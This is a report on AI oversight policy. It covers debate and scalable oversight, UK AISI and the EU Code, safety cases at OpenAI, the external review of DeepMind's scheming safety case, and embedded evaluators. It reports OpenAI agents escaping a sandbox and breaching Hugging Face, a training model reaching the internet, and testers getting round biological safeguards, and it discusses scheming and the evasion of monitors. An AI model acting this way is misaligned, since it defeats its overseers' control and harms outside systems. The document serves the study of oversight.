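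The overlap extends to their colleagues. Daniel Privitera, one of Bengio's vice-chairs, was a lead writer of the Report's first full edition. Another vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped set up the UK institute while advising the British government. Rishi Bommasani, first author of the California report, had been in the Report's writing group. Anka Reuel contributed to the California report and was a vice-chair for the European code.

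Given these connections, the drafters probably knew about debate when they left it out of the Code. Bengio's report covers research of this kind, and people who had worked on it or at the institute helped draft the Code. But the connections do not show that these people brought any findings into the Code. Someone can chair two documents and keep their contents separate, and the drafting process included many participants with their own interests.

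The phrase "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" in the Code's list of safeguards seems to come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Bengio and others that uses the same words. The Code doesn't cite the paper, but the link is convincing because the phrase is distinctive and Bengio helped write both. Bengio or another participant who knew the paper may have proposed the wording, so it could have reached the Code without an institute or the Report. This is a single case, but it suggests that an immature method is more likely to appear in a code when one of its proponents helps write the text.

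SB 53 is a weaker example. Its findings refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The Report's first full edition used the same two categories and put loss of control under malfunctions. The legislature may have taken the scheme from there, perhaps through the state's experts. Even if it did, it borrowed only a way to classify risks, which has no bearing on how to oversee a model.

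Shared ideas are much weaker evidence of influence than shared wording, because the ideas may already have been in general circulation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* came out in mid-July 2025, a few days after the Code, even though the Code's references to transparent chains of thought look like a response to it. *Loss of Oversight*, which recommends tracking the properties behind safety claims, dates from May 2026. The Code had required companies to state when their justifications would stop holding ten months earlier, so any influence between these two texts ran from the Code to the institute.

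A common idea in a law is weak evidence that the drafters read any particular paper containing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drafters who had read a paper would include its main idea 90% of the time, and drafters who had not would include it 80% of the time. Finding the idea in the law multiplies the odds that they had read the paper by 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. A distinctive phrase is stronger evidence: if 30% of those who had read the paper would use it, but only 1% of the others, finding it multiplies the odds by 30. "Human oversight" is a common idea, found in so many laws and guidelines that its presence in one more is almost no evidence that the drafters used debate research.

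### Whether a law should name a method

There is a sound case for keeping debate out of legislation, because the theory is changing faster than statutes can be amended. Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, has already needed a corrected proof and has a stronger successor. Until a statute was amended, companies would have to run the protocol it required whether or not it caught anything, which is the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn about. The international report's judgment that such methods have limited reliability also gives legislators little reason to require one.

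The European code reflects some of this caution. It acknowledges that companies may reach equal or better safety by other means, and says such innovations should count in a company's favor. A rule that specified one oversight method would work against that aim.

The counterargument is that waiting for a method to mature before mentioning it in a law or code can keep it immature, because methods nobody asks for do not get built. A frontier developer has a limited number of people who can make an oversight technique work at scale, and it will assign them first to what customers pay for and regulators check. If the law lists content filters and refusal training but not tests of human review, money will go to filters.

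California's abandoned audit clause supports this reply. The Assembly committee knew that the audit industry was too small in 2025, so it set the start date at 2030 to give auditors time to grow to meet demand. Illinois did much the same with a shorter delay. Lawmakers in both states were willing to create a duty before the means of fulfilling it were ready. The Code's entry on quantitative guarantees shows that drafters can also mention an immature technique without requiring anyone to use it, though an optional mention creates much less demand than a duty with a start date.

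The objection to naming methods is strong against a law that requires developers to use debate, but much weaker against one that requires a measurement. An authority could require developers that rely on human review of AI research to report how many planted faults their reviewers miss, with and without whatever help the company gives them. The same test could then compare debate, AI critics and giving reviewers more time, and a flawed protocol would show up in the results without any change to the law.

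Under such a rule, a company could plant easy faults, so somebody else would have to choose them and would need access to the company's reviewers, which the European code does not guarantee. The AI Office could still start under the existing text. When a signatory's report gives staff review as a reason that a model's risks are acceptable, the Office can ask how the company knows that the review works.

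## What developers do at the institutes' request, without a legal duty

The European AI Office can ask a company how it knows that its staff catch mistakes, and a company that withholds the answer risks a fine. UK AISI can ask the same question, but a developer can legally decline to answer. The institute can only test the models that companies give it access to, tell those companies what it finds, and publish enough that other people start expecting the same things of developers.

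### Access by consent

A company can choose to give UK AISI a model before release, sometimes with weakened safeguards, and the institute's testers report what they find. The company then decides whether to fix a weakness, delay the release or do neither. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary too.

A developer can also refuse in less obvious ways, such as handing over a model too late for a long experiment or sharing the model but not its training records. It does not have to let outsiders test its staff, the permission an institute would need most to find out how many faults the company's reviewers miss.

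UK AISI's findings have changed safeguards against the misuse of biology. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had been probing the protections on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 since May. OpenAI had received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and responded to some with engineering fixes and retrained classifiers (models that detect dangerous requests). In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. Developers' own work will have contributed to that gain. The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

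No comparable case for scalable oversight appears to be public. Testers who attack a safeguard can see whether the attack worked, so they can give the company a flaw that it can reproduce and fix. It would be harder to establish that reviewers overlook subtle errors in research, and less clear how to fix the problem.

Joint research could produce such a finding. Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to study chain-of-thought monitoring with the institute, and Microsoft began a research partnership with it in May 2026. But partners choose the research questions together, so a company can keep its own reviewers out of a study without formally refusing.

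### The safety case reaches OpenAI

UK AISI announced its work on safety cases in August 2024. Two months later, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies use safety cases to regulate themselves and that governments use them to regulate companies. It defined a safety case much as UK AISI does. The paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, but Marie Buhl was later the first author of UK AISI's debate sketch.

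OpenAI applied the idea to training in September 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", but it could fall short of one. OpenAI's definition describes safety cases as arguments "about risk" and doesn't say they must show that the system is safe enough, so a careful argument that the risk is high could meet it.

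Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"). The team that wants to train a model documents how it will discourage misbehavior, contain the model and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

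Some of OpenAI's plans resemble advice that UK AISI's researchers had given four months earlier in *Loss of Oversight*. Like the researchers, OpenAI would keep a model's written reasoning away from the automated graders that score the model, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It wants to store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, to preserve evidence for investigators. To keep safety arguments from expiring unnoticed, it plans to pause every affected run as soon as a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the argument.

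The debate sketch requires evidence that an agent's answers are correct even when nobody can check them directly, which is harder to provide. According to these two accounts, OpenAI's guidelines focus on containing the model, catching misconduct and not rewarding it. A developer could follow them all without learning whether its staff can tell a sound research paper from a flawed one. But OpenAI is more specific about responsibility than the sketch, which leaves open who accepts the remaining risk. At OpenAI, the senior leader of a training run is responsible for its safety case, and the company counts this in performance reviews.

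OpenAI's introduction to the guidelines names aviation and nuclear power as models and does not mention UK AISI. Neither Bu nor The Indian Express reports any credit to the institute. The clearest link is Jasmine Wang, who led a team at UK AISI before she returned to OpenAI in 2025 and co-led its safety cases program, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. She may well have brought the institute's thinking with her. But OpenAI also had a more urgent reason to act, because in July 2026 its agents had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

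The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as a process, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. Safety cases, which UK AISI had promoted for two years, now affect how at least one frontier developer works, although the company decides how much evidence is enough and can change the procedure when it likes.

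### Outsiders examine DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind had already published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which it argued that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). DeepMind reasoned that a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

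*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that DeepMind did not commission. The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

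The reviewers first read the safety case separately so that they would not adopt each other's doubts. They then analyzed it using Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that breaks an argument into claims and the evidence for each, and looked for facts that would defeat a claim. They also independently worked out how the model could cause harm and built counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

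One counter-case concerns human oversight, because DeepMind's argument depends on it more than its tests of the model suggest. A model needs exceptional stealth only if ordinary supervision would stop a less stealthy one. DeepMind's premise was that people under normal workplace supervision cannot cause severe harm, and it described its support for this as "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found neither. The closest thing was a short paragraph asserting that companies have historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them.

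That may not be true of AI systems, even if it is true of employees. An AI system can work faster than its supervisors and produce more than they can read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. The people watching it may also tire of alerts or trust its output too readily. DeepMind did not specify who would review Gemini's work or how, so readers could not judge whether the supervision would be adequate.

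The reviewers offered two historical counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and led to losses of more than $460 million. Neither case involved stealth. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which was $1 billion for financial damage. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of that, but the CrowdStrike failure meets the threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. It was an accident, but someone could have made the same change on purpose.

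In their review, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. They held DeepMind's document to the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. If it was research, some of the gaps they found matter less. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and attributed the argument's shortcomings to the state of the field.

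Their objection to the oversight premise holds in either case, because DeepMind could have supported the premise with evidence. It could have described how much of the model's work its staff read, planted some sabotage in that work, and reported how often staff noticed it. Oversight researchers study something close to this, and a public result would have given the reviewers evidence to assess.

Barrett and colleagues cite UK AISI's 2024 announcement when they explain why developers and institutes are interested in safety cases. They could do their review only because DeepMind had chosen to publish its safety case, and they acknowledge that public criticism could discourage companies from sharing future ones.

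### Does any developer use scalable oversight?

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that no frontier developer is documented to use scalable oversight protocols in production. These protocols include methods like the debates that Kenton and colleagues tested.

OpenAI's monitoring system is the most obvious possible counterexample. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it covers every frontier reinforcement learning run and staff use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Probes first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then review the model's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person should step in.

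When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the live internet. The system detected this new incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September result is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the Hugging Face attack in mind.

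This is AI supervising AI in production, so it would satisfy the definition in the International AI Safety Report's section on loss of control. It does not clearly refute Bodkin and colleagues' claim, because the monitors look for misconduct rather than mistakes. McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI had used AI critics to find errors in ChatGPT's training data, which is a better counterexample because those critics judged whether work was right. The claim is therefore probably correct for debate, but too strong if it also covers AI-assisted checking.

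Developers increasingly need something like this. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". They expect the volume of work to overwhelm reviewers well before AI produces anything experts cannot understand. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how often staff intervene in an agent's work, but a person can intervene because the code failed to run, without having understood it.

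Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question staff, without AI help, about selected pieces of research, and that work stop if nobody can explain it. They also discuss a suggestion by Chan and colleagues that companies direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether their oversight catches it. The audit would show what staff understand, and the sabotage test would show what the company's oversight as a whole detects. Neither would show whether a company uses debate or a similar method.

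A short disclosure could settle that. For each leading model, the developer would state whether debate, AI critics or a similar method had affected the model's rewards in training, or had determined which of the model's research the developer's staff accepted. The developer would also name the model that did the checking, so that outsiders could see whether a weaker system had supervised a stronger one. Stating whether a company uses such a method at all would take one sentence and reveal little to a competitor.

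### If a company withdraws access

Without early access, UK AISI could still test publicly available models, but it would learn of a weakness no sooner than an attacker could. It would also lose access to the versions with weakened safeguards. Losing early access is a real possibility, since the institute's access to major American models seems to have lapsed once already.

Relying on companies for access to models can affect an institute even if no company withdraws that access, because testers who will need future models have a reason to soften their criticism. UK AISI's directors were blunt in their letter to Burnham, which suggests they had not given in to this pressure. However, they criticized the state of safety techniques in general, and naming a company would have been riskier.

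In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four assessors, none of which is a government institute.

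Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Transluce will also see some of OpenAI's safety case documents, so outsiders will be able to compare part of the safety case process with what the company has said about it.

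In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. If OpenAI will not confirm something an employee said, Apollo may say so publicly.

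Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Employees often know about problems that an outsider has not thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

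OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October may also affect what its staff tell assessors. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, and all three said they feared their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to work openly with outsiders. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI answered that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who are unsure of the rules have reason to say less to assessors.

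The pledges let outsiders see training more closely than earlier tests of finished models did, but UK AISI and CAISI depend on developers' goodwill as much as before. OpenAI chose the assessors, negotiated what each could see and set an end date for at least two of the pilots. It linked the program to the voluntary White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* noted that California had sued the company that same week over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control. The program may continue for as long as this political and legal pressure does.

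None of the announced assessments measures whether OpenAI's staff can judge research they could not have done themselves. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight weeks of further work after the pilot, in early 2027, partly on how test results inform decisions to release a model. UK AISI could ask OpenAI to add a test of its human reviewers to this second phase, but OpenAI would be free to refuse.
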